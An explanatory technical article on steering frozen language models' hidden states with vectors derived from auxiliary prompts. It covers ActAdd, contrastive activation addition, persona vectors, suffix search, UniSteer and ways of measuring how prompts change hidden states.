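# Steering a language model's hidden states with auxiliary prompts

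## What are hidden states, and what does it mean to steer them with a second prompt?

A language model is a program that takes a text, called the prompt, and computes how probable each possible next word or piece of a word is. Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that process text in a stack of layers. After each layer, a transformer holds a long list of numbers for every piece of the text, and these lists are its hidden states. Steering with an auxiliary prompt means running the model on a second text, the auxiliary prompt, recording some of the hidden states, and using them to alter the model's hidden states as it processes the main prompt, the one whose output matters. The model runs on the auxiliary prompt only to produce hidden states. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, so the model is called frozen.

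A more familiar way to change what a model does is prompt steering, which means writing an instruction or some examples into the input. Some authors call this simply "steering", but *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) notes that usage and reserves the word for vectors injected into a running model. An instruction enters as text and passes through every layer, while an injected vector enters partway through the layers and corresponds to no text in the main prompt.

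### From tokens to hidden states

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of d numbers, in a table. Each model has a fixed d, which is 768 in the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, 1,600 in the largest, and 4,096 in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open Chinese model from 2026. The embedding of "bank" is the same whether the sentence is about rivers or loans, so the model has to distinguish the two meanings in its layers.

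Each layer contains two blocks, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The first, the attention block, moves information between tokens. It multiplies a token's hidden state by one matrix to get a "query", and multiplies the hidden states of that token and all earlier ones by two other matrices to get a "key" and a "value" for each. The dot product of the query with a key, after scaling, gives a score for that pair of tokens. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the block uses these weights to sum the values. Several "heads" do this in parallel, each with its own matrices. Their results are joined end to end to form the attention output vector for that token, which the output matrix converts into an update of d numbers. In models of this kind, a token receives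 information only from itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at "bank" can pick up something from "river" earlier in the sentence, but not the reverse.

The feed-forward block works on each token separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a longer list, applies a simple non-linear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to d numbers. Both blocks in a modern transformer work on a normalised copy of the hidden state, rescaled to a standard size, and leave the hidden state itself unscaled.

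The two blocks together make up one layer:

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention + feed-forward

Here h(l) is the hidden state of one token after l layers, and the other two terms are the outputs of the next layer's attention and feed-forward blocks. The feed-forward block comes second, so its input is h(l) plus the attention output. After the last layer, the model normalises the final token's hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns those scores into probabilities.

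The plus signs matter most for steering, because each layer adds to h(l) rather than replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. It is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far, and does no computing of its own. Every block takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so one layer can affect a later one only through the stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the residual stream is the only channel between components in a standard transformer, across both layers and token positions. Changing the stream at one point can therefore change the input of every later component.

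### The basic edit

The simplest change adds one vector to one hidden state:

h' = h + αv

In this formula, h is the hidden state of a chosen token after a chosen layer, v is the steering vector, and α is the strength. Both h and v are lists of d numbers. Setting α to 0 leaves the hidden state unchanged, and a negative α moves it in the opposite direction. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) describes the standard form of the method as adding a single vector at a single layer with a coefficient α. This takes a few lines of code, which pause the run after layer l, add αv, and resume.

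Why should an addition at layer 10 still matter at layer 40? Write u(k) for the total update that layer k makes in an ordinary run, and u'(k) for the update the same layer makes after the edit. In the ordinary run the final hidden state is h(l) plus all the later u(k). In the edited run it is h(l) + αv plus all the later u'(k). Subtracting one from the other leaves

h'(L) − h(L) = αv + the sum of all the differences u'(k) − u(k),

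where L is the last layer. The edit thus has two effects. The vector itself travels down the sum to the end, where it shifts the scores of the vocabulary directly. And every later layer receives a different input, so it computes a different update. *Σ-Mem* (2026) spells this out for attention: the matrices that produce queries, keys and values stay frozen, but the hidden states they multiply have changed, so the queries, keys and values change too.

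The direct effect is easy to calculate from v, but the indirect effect is harder because it depends on what else the hidden state contains. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that a fixed vector can be reused in any context, but its influence on the output varies with the hidden state it is added to and the computation that follows. Size also matters because each block normalises its input, so a vector that dominates a short hidden state may have little effect on a long one. Lu and colleagues therefore multiply their α by the length of the hidden state they are editing.

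Later layers may also cancel part of the vector. Elhage and colleagues write that information added to the residual stream persists unless another layer actively deletes it, and they report hints that some neurons and attention heads do this by adding back roughly the negative of what they take in. In the formula above, such a deletion would appear as a u'(k) that cancels part of αv. The residual stream delivers the vector to the next layer, but its effect twenty layers later has to be measured by experiment.

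Adding αv to one token's hidden state also affects other tokens, but only later ones. The edit leaves their hidden states at that layer unchanged and alters them in the layers above, where their attention blocks use the edited token's hidden state.

In some recent models, the plain sum no longer holds exactly. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes an architecture that widens the residual stream into several parallel streams, which a small matrix mixes before each update. The matrix's rows and columns are forced to sum to one, so mixing can spread an added vector across the streams but leaves its total unchanged. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of this mixing in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 43 layers and four streams. Switching off all mixing in the later half of the network raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts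 text) by only 1.9%, while switching it off in the earlier half raised it by 41%. An edit in the later half of that model would thus behave much as it does in an ordinary transformer, except that one must first choose which of the four streams to edit, a choice that does not arise in the older literature. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) observes that most tools for studying the inside of language models assume a single stream and do not carry over directly.

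### Three jobs for an auxiliary prompt

The formula h' = h + αv does not specify where v comes from. Researchers can derive v from auxiliary prompts, and they use such prompts in three ways that are easy to confuse because all three are called steering.

A researcher can use an auxiliary prompt to compute one fixed vector, then add it to the hidden states of any input. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted the hidden states of "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from those of "I talk about weddings constantly". Adding the resulting vector made the model continue an unrelated story opening by talking about a wedding.

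It can also yield a new vector for each input, in which case the auxiliary prompt contains the input itself. *Contrastive Prompting Enhances Sentence Embeddings in LLMs through Inference-Time Steering* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to improve sentence embeddings, which are single vectors that represent the meaning of a whole text. The method runs each sentence a second time inside a prompt that asks for the sentence's irrelevant information, then subtracts that run's attention output vector from the main run's.

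A hidden state from the auxiliary run can also replace one in the main run instead of being added to it, which is called patching. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) ran a model on a few worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and copied one hidden state from that run into a run without examples. The patched run kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that the examples gave, compared with 10–20% for a run with neither the examples nor the copied state.

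The main worry with a fixed vector is whether it generalises to inputs that nobody had seen when it was made. Making a new vector for each input avoids that worry but requires a full or partial extra run every time. Cheng and colleagues reduce the extra computation by stopping the auxiliary run at the early layer where they make the change. Patching discards whatever the replaced hidden state held, so it works only where that loss does no harm. Hendel and colleagues leave the query word alone and patch the arrow symbol that follows it, a token whose own content is dispensable.

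### Where the idea came from

The first steering vectors were found by search rather than taken from prompts. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) traces them to 2019, when Subramani and his colleagues asked whether a single vector could make a frozen LSTM produce a given sentence word for word. LSTMs are recurrent networks that transformers soon displaced. A single vector could do this, but searching for each one was very slow.

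In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) studied the same question in a transformer, the 12-layer GPT-2, whose hidden states are vectors of 768 numbers. For each target sentence, they added a random vector to the hidden states at a chosen layer, then adjusted the vector by gradient descent for up to 500 steps to raise the probability the model gave to the sentence. To test the vector, they gave the model only it and a start-of-text marker, and had the model write the most probable token at each step. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures the overlap of short word sequences with the target and reaches 100 for a perfect copy.

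On 256 sentences from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia, a vector added after the attention block of layer 6 scored 100 when added at every token and 99.8 when added only at the first. In the second case, later tokens could receive the information only through attention, so the result shows how far a single edit can spread. The location of the edit within the model mattered a great deal. The same procedure scored under 7 just before the final scoring matrix and only 34 at the embeddings, even though a vector added there enters the same residual stream ahead of all twelve layers.

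Such a vector is large enough to simply store a sentence. By Subramani and colleagues' count, its 768 numbers take up 1,536 bytes at ordinary precision, while a sentence of 128 words takes about 900. To test whether the vectors were only storing text, the researchers also searched for vectors for the same book sentences with the words shuffled, and for strings of random tokens. Recovery was best for the real sentences, worse for the shuffled ones and worst for the random tokens. So the vectors rely on what the model has learned about language, though the experiment does not rule out that they also store much of the text directly.

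Arithmetic on the vectors gives better evidence that they carry meaning. Subramani and colleagues averaged the vectors of 100 positive restaurant reviews, did the same for 100 negative ones, and took the difference between the two averages. When they added this difference to the vector for "the taste is excellent!", the output stayed the same at a strength of 1, but at a strength of 2 the model wrote "the taste is unpleasant." This steers the model toward a quality instead of a specific sentence, which is what most people now mean by steering. Under Subramani's original, much stricter definition, a steering vector for a sentence had to make the model produce exactly that sentence.

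The 2022 paper also includes an early comparison between injecting a vector into the layers and placing vectors in the input. Subramani and colleagues tried to recover the book sentences by putting between 1 and 50 optimised vectors in front of the input embeddings, where every token could attend to them. One input vector scored 81.7, five scored 94.3 and ten scored 98.7. Twenty and fifty brought no further gain, at 98.6 and 98.5. None of these scores matched that of a single vector injected into the layers.

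In this comparison, 768 numbers in the middle of the network did slightly better than 7,680 at its input. Input vectors fall only slightly short when there are ten or more of them. They were unconstrained lists of numbers found by gradient descent, so the comparison did not test written instructions. Copying a sentence exactly is also very different from making a model more polite or concise.

The 2022 method needed a new search for every vector, with a target sentence and up to 500 rounds of adjustment. Turner and colleagues avoided this search by subtracting the hidden states of two very short auxiliary prompts, which required no optimisation or labelled data. To get a vector for positive sentiment, they ran the model once on "Love" and once on "Hate" and subtracted the second set of hidden states from the first. Gradient descent selects a vector because it produces the desired output,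 but subtraction doesn't offer that guarantee. It relies on a guess that the model's hidden states differ in the way the words do.

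## How does an auxiliary prompt become a vector that can be injected?

Subtraction isolates one quality only if the two texts differ in little else. Most methods for making steering vectors try to ensure this by choosing the texts carefully or by using so many that their other differences average out. The simplest method uses only two words, one for each text.

### One pair of prompts

Turner and colleagues call their method Activation Addition, or ActAdd. To make a model's output more loving, it works as follows:

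1. Choose a prompt that shows the quality ("Love") and one that shows its opposite ("Hate"). Choose also a layer l, a strength α and a token position in the main prompt.
2. Split both prompts into tokens and pad the shorter one on the right until they have the same number.
3. Run the model on each prompt and record the hidden states that enter layer l, one for every token.
4. Subtract the "Hate" states from the "Love" states, token by token.
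5. Run the main prompt as far as layer l, multiply the difference by α, add it to the main prompt's hidden states at the chosen position, and let the remaining layers run.

The result is a short sequence of vectors, one for each token of the padded prompts. Turner and colleagues found the layer and strength by trying different values, and they give 15 as a rough upper limit for the strength.

A toy model makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose each prompt is one token long and a hidden state holds only three numbers. "Love" gives (4, 1, 0) and "Hate" gives (−2, 1, 2), so

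v = (4, 1, 0) − (−2, 1, 2) = (6, 0, −2).

If the main prompt's hidden state is (1, 3, 2) and α is 0.5, the edited state is

(1, 3, 2) + 0.5 × (6, 0, −2) = (4, 3, 1).

The second number was 1 in both auxiliary runs, so it cancels, and the main prompt keeps its value of 3. With α at −0.5, the same vector pushes towards "Hate" and gives (−2, 3, 3).

The second prompt can be blank instead of an opposite of the first. Turner and colleagues subtracted the hidden states for a blank prompt from those for "weddings" and added the result to GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2, at layer 16 with a strength of 1. They then measured how well the model predicted sentences from 300,000 web documents, half of which contained a word such as "bride" or "honeymoon". The vector improved predictions on wedding-related sentences, and predictions on unrelated sentences stayed about as good as before. The tokens that gained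 the most probability were mostly related to weddings, while those that lost the most had no common theme and changed much less. This is fairly direct evidence that the subtraction picked out the topic, at least for a topic with such a distinctive vocabulary.

ActAdd had more modest effects on broader qualities of text. On prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, it lowered the average toxicity score of OPT, an open model from Meta, from 0.134 to 0.112, but raised its disfluency score from 8.9 to 13.8. The toxicity score of the newer LLaMA-3 fell only from 0.114 to 0.108. ActAdd did better on film reviews, which the model had to continue with the opposite sentiment. It beat all rival methods at turning negative reviews positive. One rival was better at turning positive reviews negative, but its text was far less fluent, with a disfluency score of 68.4 against ActAdd's 24.2.

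### What subtraction cancels and what it leaves in

Some of the cancelling is exact. Since no token receives information from later ones, two prompts with the same opening have identical hidden states up to the first token that differs, and subtraction gives zero there. After that point the cancelling is approximate. It helps to pretend that each hidden state is a plain sum:

h₊ = shared + q₊ + e₊

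h₋ = shared + q₋ + e₋

The shared part covers whatever the two runs have in common, such as repeated wording, the token's position in the text, and the general fact that this is English prose. The q terms stand for the quality of interest and the e terms for everything else that differs. Subtracting gives

v = (q₊ − q₋) + (e₊ − e₋).

The shared part is gone, but accidental differences between the two sets of texts remain. If the polite texts are longer than the rude ones, v also reflects length. If the polite texts are mostly about hotels and the rude ones about football, v also reflects that difference in topic. The same happens if one set is formal and the other uses slang, and the arithmetic can't separate any of these differences from politeness. Real hidden states also aren't plain sums, because the layers are non-linear and the same word affects the hidden state differently in different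 contexts.

Even wording that two prompts share cancels only if it lines up. One pair is "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". If every word is one token and the shorter prompt is padded on the right, only "I" lines up. ActAdd then subtracts "do" from "talk", "not" from "about", "talk" from "weddings" and "about" from "constantly", and it subtracts the final "weddings" and "constantly" from padding. The vector still worked, so steering toward a topic can evidently work despite poor alignment, though steering toward a subtler quality might not.

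The second prompt also determines what the subtraction removes. Subtracting "Hate" from "Love" removes what the two words have in common, including that both name a strong emotion. Subtracting a blank prompt instead leaves this in, so the vector may make the text more emotional as well as more loving.

### Averaging over many pairs

Contrastive activation addition, or CAA, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the single pair with many. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, summarises the recipe. For each pair, CAA takes the hidden state of the last token at one layer and subtracts the negative from the positive. It then averages the differences over all N pairs:

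v = (1/N) × the sum of all (h₊ − h₋).

ActAdd adds its vectors at one place in the main prompt, while CAA adds its single vector at every token as the model generates its answer.

The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so v is also the mean hidden state of the positive texts minus that of the negative texts. This is why people call the method difference in means. Pairing the same texts differently would therefore give the same v. Pairing is still useful because it makes the author write two sets that match in topic and wording.

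Averaging over many pairs reduces the accidental differences that vary from pair to pair, but not those that every pair shares. The accidental difference in each pair is the sum of a part b that is the same in every pair and a part r that varies randomly around zero. The average keeps b in full, while r shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs, so a hundred independent pairs cut it to about a tenth. In the toy model, the first pair gave (6, 0, −2). If the −2 came from a difference in length, a second pair in which the length differs the other way can cancel it. With states (5, 2, 3) and (−1, 2, 1), the second pair gives (6, 0, 2), and the average of the two is (6, 0, 0). If the positive text had been shorter in both pairs, the −2 would have remained, however many pairs of the same kind were added.

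Someone building a vector from multiple-choice questions with the answers A and B could append the letter of the wanted answer to one copy of each question and the other letter to a second copy. The text before the letter is identical in both copies, so it cancels exactly when one copy's hidden states are subtracted from the other's. But if the wanted answer is always A, the vector will contain the difference between the letters A and B as well as the behaviour. Swapping the answers' letters in half the questions makes this difference average out.

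Such leftovers did no visible harm in one case that Akar tested, a vector for answering in German. The original version contrasted German questions and answers with their English versions, and Akar took the hidden state of the second-to-last token of the answer. This vector can pick up the language of the question as well as that of the answer. In a tighter version, the question was always in English and only the language of the answer changed. Akar compared the two vectors by using each as the target of the search procedure described further down. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, answered in German 53.3% of the time with either version. Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, did so 80% of the time with the original version and 83.3% with the tighter one, a difference of one answer out of 30. Perhaps the original version worked about as well because the language of the question and the language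 of the answer push the model the same way. A leftover that pushed the model away from the intended quality could do more harm.

Other methods start from the same contrasts but summarise them differently. Representation engineering, from Zou and colleagues, runs principal component analysis on the difference vectors to find the direction along which they vary most. Inference-time intervention, from Li and colleagues, trains a small classifier on each attention head to tell true statements from false ones, then shifts only the heads where the classifier does best, along their difference in means. Akar notes that researchers haven't settled which construction is best. Im and Li found that differences in means outperform the alternatives, while Pres and colleagues argue that CAA works less well than earlier results suggested.

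### Persona vectors

Because a behaviour such as flattery is hard to capture in a word or a letter, Chen, Arditi and colleagues had the model act it out. Their persona vectors, introduced in 2025, cover character traits such as evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts). Another language model takes a short description of the trait and writes pairs of opposing instructions, one asking for the trait and one for its absence, together with questions likely to bring it out. The model to be steered answers every question under both instructions. A judge model scores the answers, and the researchers discard those that didn't follow the instruction given. They average the hidden states over the tokens of each remaining answer, and the persona vector is the difference between the two groups' means.

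There is more reason to think this vector represents behaviour than the one from "Love" and "Hate", because its hidden states come from text in which the model is showing the trait. Both groups answer the same questions, so differences in topic mostly cancel. But sycophantic answers probably open with agreement and sound warmer than neutral ones, and it's hard to say how much of this is the trait and how much is just style. If the instruction is still in the context when the researchers record the hidden states, the vector can also encode part of the instruction.

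Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSteer*, tested the averaging step on the same traits. They built each vector as a difference in means from 512 examples that a GPT model had picked for strong expression of the trait. A judge model then scored how strongly the steered answers showed the trait, and the average counted only answers with a coherence score above 40. The vectors raised the average from 19 to 67 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 5 to 81 in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 4 to 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Principal component analysis did much worse on Llama-3.2-1B (34) and Qwen2.5-7B (37), and slightly better on Qwen2.5-1.5B (31). The difference in means looks like the better default, although the same method and examples can evidently succeed in one model and largely fail in a smaller model from the same family.

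### Who should write the texts?

Chen and colleagues take their texts from the model they want to steer, but a person or a stronger model can write them instead. In a comparable experiment from November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make the small Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics by editing its weights without any training. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The main obstacle had been repetition. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reports that 93% of Qwen's answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens before the edit, typically because the model was repeating the same few lines. The edit reduced this to 33%.

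Steering leaves a model's weights unchanged, but Zhi Wang and three co-authors at UC San Diego argue in a post, *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026), that the weight edit is equivalent to steering along a fixed vector, with a strength that depends on the model's current internal state. This is easy to check from Barry's account of the edit.

Astra first wrote four pairs of short texts. Each pair contained a piece of productive reasoning and a version of the same reasoning stuck in a loop. Astra ran Qwen on all eight texts and averaged the hidden states at one layer, separately for the looping and productive texts. It then subtracted the productive average from the looping average and scaled the difference to length 1. The result is v, the loop direction. This method is called difference in means, and the eight texts are its auxiliary prompts.

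Astra then turned to the last matrix of the feed-forward block in layers 15 and 19. The columns of that matrix, w₁, w₂ and so on, are vectors as long as a hidden state. For each token the block computes a list of numbers a₁, a₂ and so on, and its output is the sum of all aⱼwⱼ. Astra replaced some of the columns by

wⱼ − k(v·wⱼ)v,

where the dot product v·wⱼ measures how far the column points along the loop direction and k sets the size of the correction. The block's output therefore changes by

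−k × (the sum of aⱼ(v·wⱼ) over the edited columns) × v.

This correction has the same form as the basic edit, αv, except that the model computes a new α at every token. When the edited columns push towards looping, α is negative and the edit pushes the other way. When they are inactive, α is close to zero and the edit does almost nothing. With k = 1, the correction cancels the push. Astra settled on k = 6 for 64 columns in each of the two layers, which turns a push of +1 into one of −5.

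The direction mattered. The unedited model scored about 9% on training problems. Correcting every column with k = 1 raised accuracy to 33%, while a random direction in place of v gave 12.5%. Astra took 15 minutes to find v and about eight hours to choose the columns and the size of the correction.

ZhiW found the eight short synthetic texts substantially more effective than Qwen's own answers, but Barry found a smaller gap. Barry used a simple repetition detector to label tokens in Qwen's own answers as looping or productive, took the difference in means, and compared the resulting direction with Astra's. For each direction, Barry used a linear program (a standard method for optimising under linear constraints) to choose which columns to change and by how much. Astra's direction reached 51.7% on MATH-500 and 69.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while the direction from Qwen's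 own answers reached 47.8% and 65.4%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, the direction from Qwen's own answers scored slightly higher, at 60.4% to 59.7%. The linear program fitted new strengths to each direction, which may have compensated for a poorer one.

If written texts have any advantage, it is probably that their looping and productive examples differ in fewer incidental ways. In a model's own answer, the loop comes after the productive reasoning, so the average over the looping tokens differs from the productive average in position as well as in repetition. Each of Astra's looping texts has a partner with the same reasoning, so the subject matter cancels out when the averages are subtracted. A model may represent a staged loop differently from one it has fallen into, but in this case the staged loops were close enough.

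### Searching for a text that yields the vector

With all of these recipes, someone has to think of suitable texts. A search procedure can find a text instead, and Akar used one, ActGCG, to connect texts and vectors in both directions. ActGCG starts from an existing steering vector and looks for a suffix, a string of tokens appended to the prompt, that changes the hidden states the way the vector would.

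Chat models put a few fixed marker tokens between the user's prompt and the start of the answer. Akar ran each prompt, added the German vector at those tokens in four layers, and recorded the resulting hidden states as the target. The search for a suffix that brings the hidden states close to this target began with twenty x's. Each of its 250 steps used gradients to list 256 promising replacements for every token of the suffix, tried 512 versions with one token replaced, and kept the version whose hidden states were closest to the target. Distance was measured as the sum of squared distances over the marker tokens and the four layers. The resulting suffixes are mostly unreadable, but with them Gemma-2-2B answered 86.7% of 30 English prompts in German. With suffixes from an older form of the search, which targets a fixed German opening sentence instead of hidden states, it answered 36.7% in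 German.

Akar then turned the text back into a vector by recording the hidden states at each prompt's marker tokens with and without the suffix, and taking the difference. This is an ActAdd-style contrast with auxiliary text found by a machine. Adding the average of the 30 differences at a strength of 2, with no suffix present, gave 80% German answers, compared with 90% for the original vector. Using each prompt's own difference gave only 63.3%. At a strength of 1, the average gave 66.7% and the individual differences gave 50%. The average probably worked better because each suffix contains different irrelevant tokens, whose effects averaging removes.

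These results are limited because Akar tested the average on the same 30 prompts that produced it. The search also needed an existing steering vector as its target, so it doesn't yet remove the need to write contrasting texts. Akar suggests that taking the target from another model that already shows the desired behaviour would remove the dependence on an existing vector.

A variant of the search produces readable text that works across prompts. Akar optimised one suffix for 20 prompts together, and it produced German answers on 73.3% of 30 new prompts. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the suffix as fluent text halfway through the search, the figure rose to 96.7%. The search must be restricted to real tokens to produce usable text. Free vectors used in place of tokens reached 96.7% at a strength of 1, compared with 53.3% for real tokens, but replacing each free vector with the nearest real token gave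 a string that produced no German.

### From a description straight to an edit

UniSteer, by Shi and colleagues, replaces the fixed vector with a separately trained network. The user describes the wanted behaviour in words, for example "Be concise and harmless", and the network computes how each hidden state should change.

To train it, Shi and colleagues ran a frozen model on a corpus of about 270,000 examples, recorded hidden states at several layers and tokens, and paired each one with a description of the text it came from. They then used flow matching, a technique from image generation. It takes a recorded hidden state h, draws a vector of random noise z of the same length, and mixes them:

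x = (1 − t)z + th, with t between 0 and 1.

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the real hidden state. The network receives x, t, the description, the layer and the token position, and it learns to predict h − z, the direction from the noise to the hidden state. After training, starting from noise and following the predicted direction in small steps produces a hidden state typical of the description. In this sense the network has learned the distribution of hidden states for each description.

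UniSteer takes a hidden state from the main run and moves it back towards noise, conditioned on a description of how it is now. It then moves the hidden state forward again, conditioned on a description of how it should be, and puts the result back into the model. A strength between 0 and 1 sets how far back the hidden state goes. At 0 nothing changes, and at 1 it goes all the way to noise before the network rebuilds it. The same description will generally change two hidden states differently, whereas adding one fixed vector at one strength changes every hidden state in the same way.

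Shi and colleagues saw this in a task where the answer had to start with a given phrase. They built a CAA vector for that requirement and compared its direction with that of UniSteer's change at each token. The two matched much more closely at the opening tokens, where the requirement applies, than in the middle or at the end of the answer.

On the persona traits, UniSteer had the highest average score in all three models: 72 in Llama-3.2-1B, 78 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 82 in Qwen2.5-7B. Its lead over difference in means was largest in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where difference in means scored only 28. In Qwen2.5-7B the lead was about one point, which is hardly enough to justify training a second network for that purpose alone. On TruthfulQA, which tests for truthful and informative answers, UniSteer came first only in Qwen2.5-7B.

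Requests with many parts remained hard. When prompts set ten requirements at once, Qwen2.5-7B satisfied 10.4% of them unsteered, 10.0% with difference in means, and 13.1% with UniSteer. UniSteer has an advantage here because the user can put all ten requirements into one description, while the older methods add separate vectors that may interfere with one another.

UniSteer's training corpus included data from the persona and concept benchmarks on which Shi and colleagues then tested it, so the scores are weak evidence of how it would handle a description unlike anything in its training. They also haven't tried it on long texts, multi-turn conversations or multi-step mathematics. For a single trait that is easy to illustrate with examples, difference in means still needs much less data and computation, since it uses a few hundred texts at most and requires no training.

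## How does a prompt change the hidden states of the text it is applied to, and how is that measured?

Every method for making a steering vector depends on a prompt changing a model's hidden states in a consistent way. If a question about emotion pushed different stories' hidden states in different directions, the changes would average out to almost nothing. Researchers check for consistency by running the same texts under two prompts and comparing the hidden states. They use several measures for this comparison, none of which captures every aspect of the change.

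### Measures of change

One way to measure how a prompt changes a text's hidden states is to compare the state at the same layer and token under two prompts, A and B, which give hᴬ and hᴮ. The distance between them is the length of hᴮ − hᴬ, and dividing it by the length of hᴬ makes it comparable across layers. Cosine similarity is the dot product of hᴬ and hᴮ divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when both point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. The "Love" vector moved the toy hidden state from (1, 3, 2) to (4, 3, 1), a distance of about 3.2, and the cosine similarity between the old and new states is 0.79.

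Neither number identifies what has changed, since a switch from polite to rude may cover the same distance as a switch from English to German. Cosine similarity can also mislead because hidden states at one layer tend to share a large common component, so even unrelated texts can look alike. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) reduce this effect in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* by subtracting the average hidden state from both vectors before comparing them.

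A linear probe tests hidden states for one property, which the researcher must choose in advance. It is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The researcher labels some texts, say as positive or negative reviews, fits the weights on their hidden states, and tests the probe on new texts. High accuracy on the new texts means that a weighted sum is enough to read off the property. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, since the hidden states may contain the information in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

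The logit lens decodes a hidden state into words without needing labels. Researchers take the matrix that scores the vocabulary after the last layer, apply it to a hidden state from an earlier layer, and look at the top-scoring tokens. Work on sentence embeddings uses the same method to see which words score highest for an embedding. The method returns only single tokens, and it works only to the extent that the earlier layer represents information the same way the last layer does.

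De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested the J-lens, a newer method related to the logit lens, on 102 short passages that hint at a concept without naming it. For example, a passage about a telegram and a ration book hints at "war". At layer 42 of Qwen3.6-27B, the concept was among the J-lens's top ten tokens for only 10.8% of the passages. A system that describes hidden states in full sentences identified the concept for 48% when given eight tries. A concept can therefore be present in the hidden state even when it is missing from the J-lens's top ten tokens.

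To see how a prompt arranges many texts relative to one another, researchers build a table of the distances between the hidden states of every pair of texts. They then build a second table of target distances from the texts' labels. If the prompt asks how many people are in a picture, the target distance between a picture of two people and a picture of five is 3. A rank correlation between the two tables measures how closely the arrangement of the hidden states follows the count.

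The silhouette score does something similar for categories. For each text, take the average distance a to the other texts in its category and the average distance b to the nearest other category, and compute

(b − a) / max(a, b).

The score approaches 1 when groups are tight and far apart. It falls below 0 for a text that lies closer to another group than to its own.

### Information a model holds and information it uses

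A property that these measures detect may not affect what the model does. The later layers read the residual stream through different weights from the probe's, and if those weights don't pick up the direction the probe found, removing that direction won't change the output. The property may also just correlate with something the model does use. For example, a probe for angry reviews might succeed by detecting short sentences.

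Patching tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. The researcher replaces one hidden state in a run under prompt A with its counterpart from a run under prompt B. If the model then answers prompt B, the later layers must have used something that the new state contains and the old one lacks. If the answer doesn't change, that is weaker evidence that the state is unused, because the later layers can still get the old information from other tokens. A replacement that is constructed artificially, rather than taken from a real run, may be so unlike any natural hidden state that the output changes for reasons unrelated to the property being studied.

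### The same items under two questions

*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (Cheng and Kriegeskorte, 2026) combines distances, distance tables and replacement. It studies three language models (OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B) and three models that also take images (BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B). It uses three text datasets and three image datasets. Each dataset varies two properties, so a question can be about either one. One dataset has 1,920 short stories that cross eight emotions with eight topics. Another has 1,000 photographs with varying numbers of people.

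Cheng and Kriegeskorte used prompts that were open questions ("What emotion does this text express?"), yes-or-no questions ("Does this text express joy?"), or irrelevant questions ("What is the capital of France?"), and combined them into six groups of pairs. At every layer, they recorded the hidden state of the last input token, just before the model begins its answer.

Changing the question changed the hidden states more at deeper layers. For pairs of open questions about different properties, the squared distance between the two runs, divided by the squared length of the states under prompt A, was between 0.0001 and 0.01 in early layers and between 0.1 and 1 in the top layers. Without squaring, the change grew from roughly 1–10% of a hidden state's length to 30–100%. This is partly because, in the language models, the last token is the same piece of formatting under both questions. Its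 embedding is therefore identical, and differences in the questions' wording can affect its hidden state only through attention. Pairs that started from an irrelevant question produced the largest change, and pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same property produced the smallest.

The hidden states also moved into the arrangement the question required. In LLaVA-OneVision, the hidden states for the photographs were arranged by number of people when the prompt was "How many people are in this image?" but not when it was "Are there people in this image?" Across models and datasets, the match with prompt B's target table rose with depth, and in the top layers it was clearly higher under prompt B than under prompt A.

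How complicated is this change? Cheng and Kriegeskorte looked for a single map, the same for every item, that turns the hidden states under prompt A into those under prompt B. They fitted five kinds, each more flexible than the last:

| Map | Formula | Effect on distances between items |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | mᴮ + (h − mᴬ) | none |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | mᴮ + cQ(h − mᴬ) | multiplies every distance by c |
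| Rotation with separate scaling | mᴮ + DQ(h − mᴬ) | changes some distances more than others |
| Affine map | mᴮ + M(h − mᴬ) | the same, but along any directions |
| Nonlinear map | mᴮ + g(h − mᴬ) | can also bend the arrangement |

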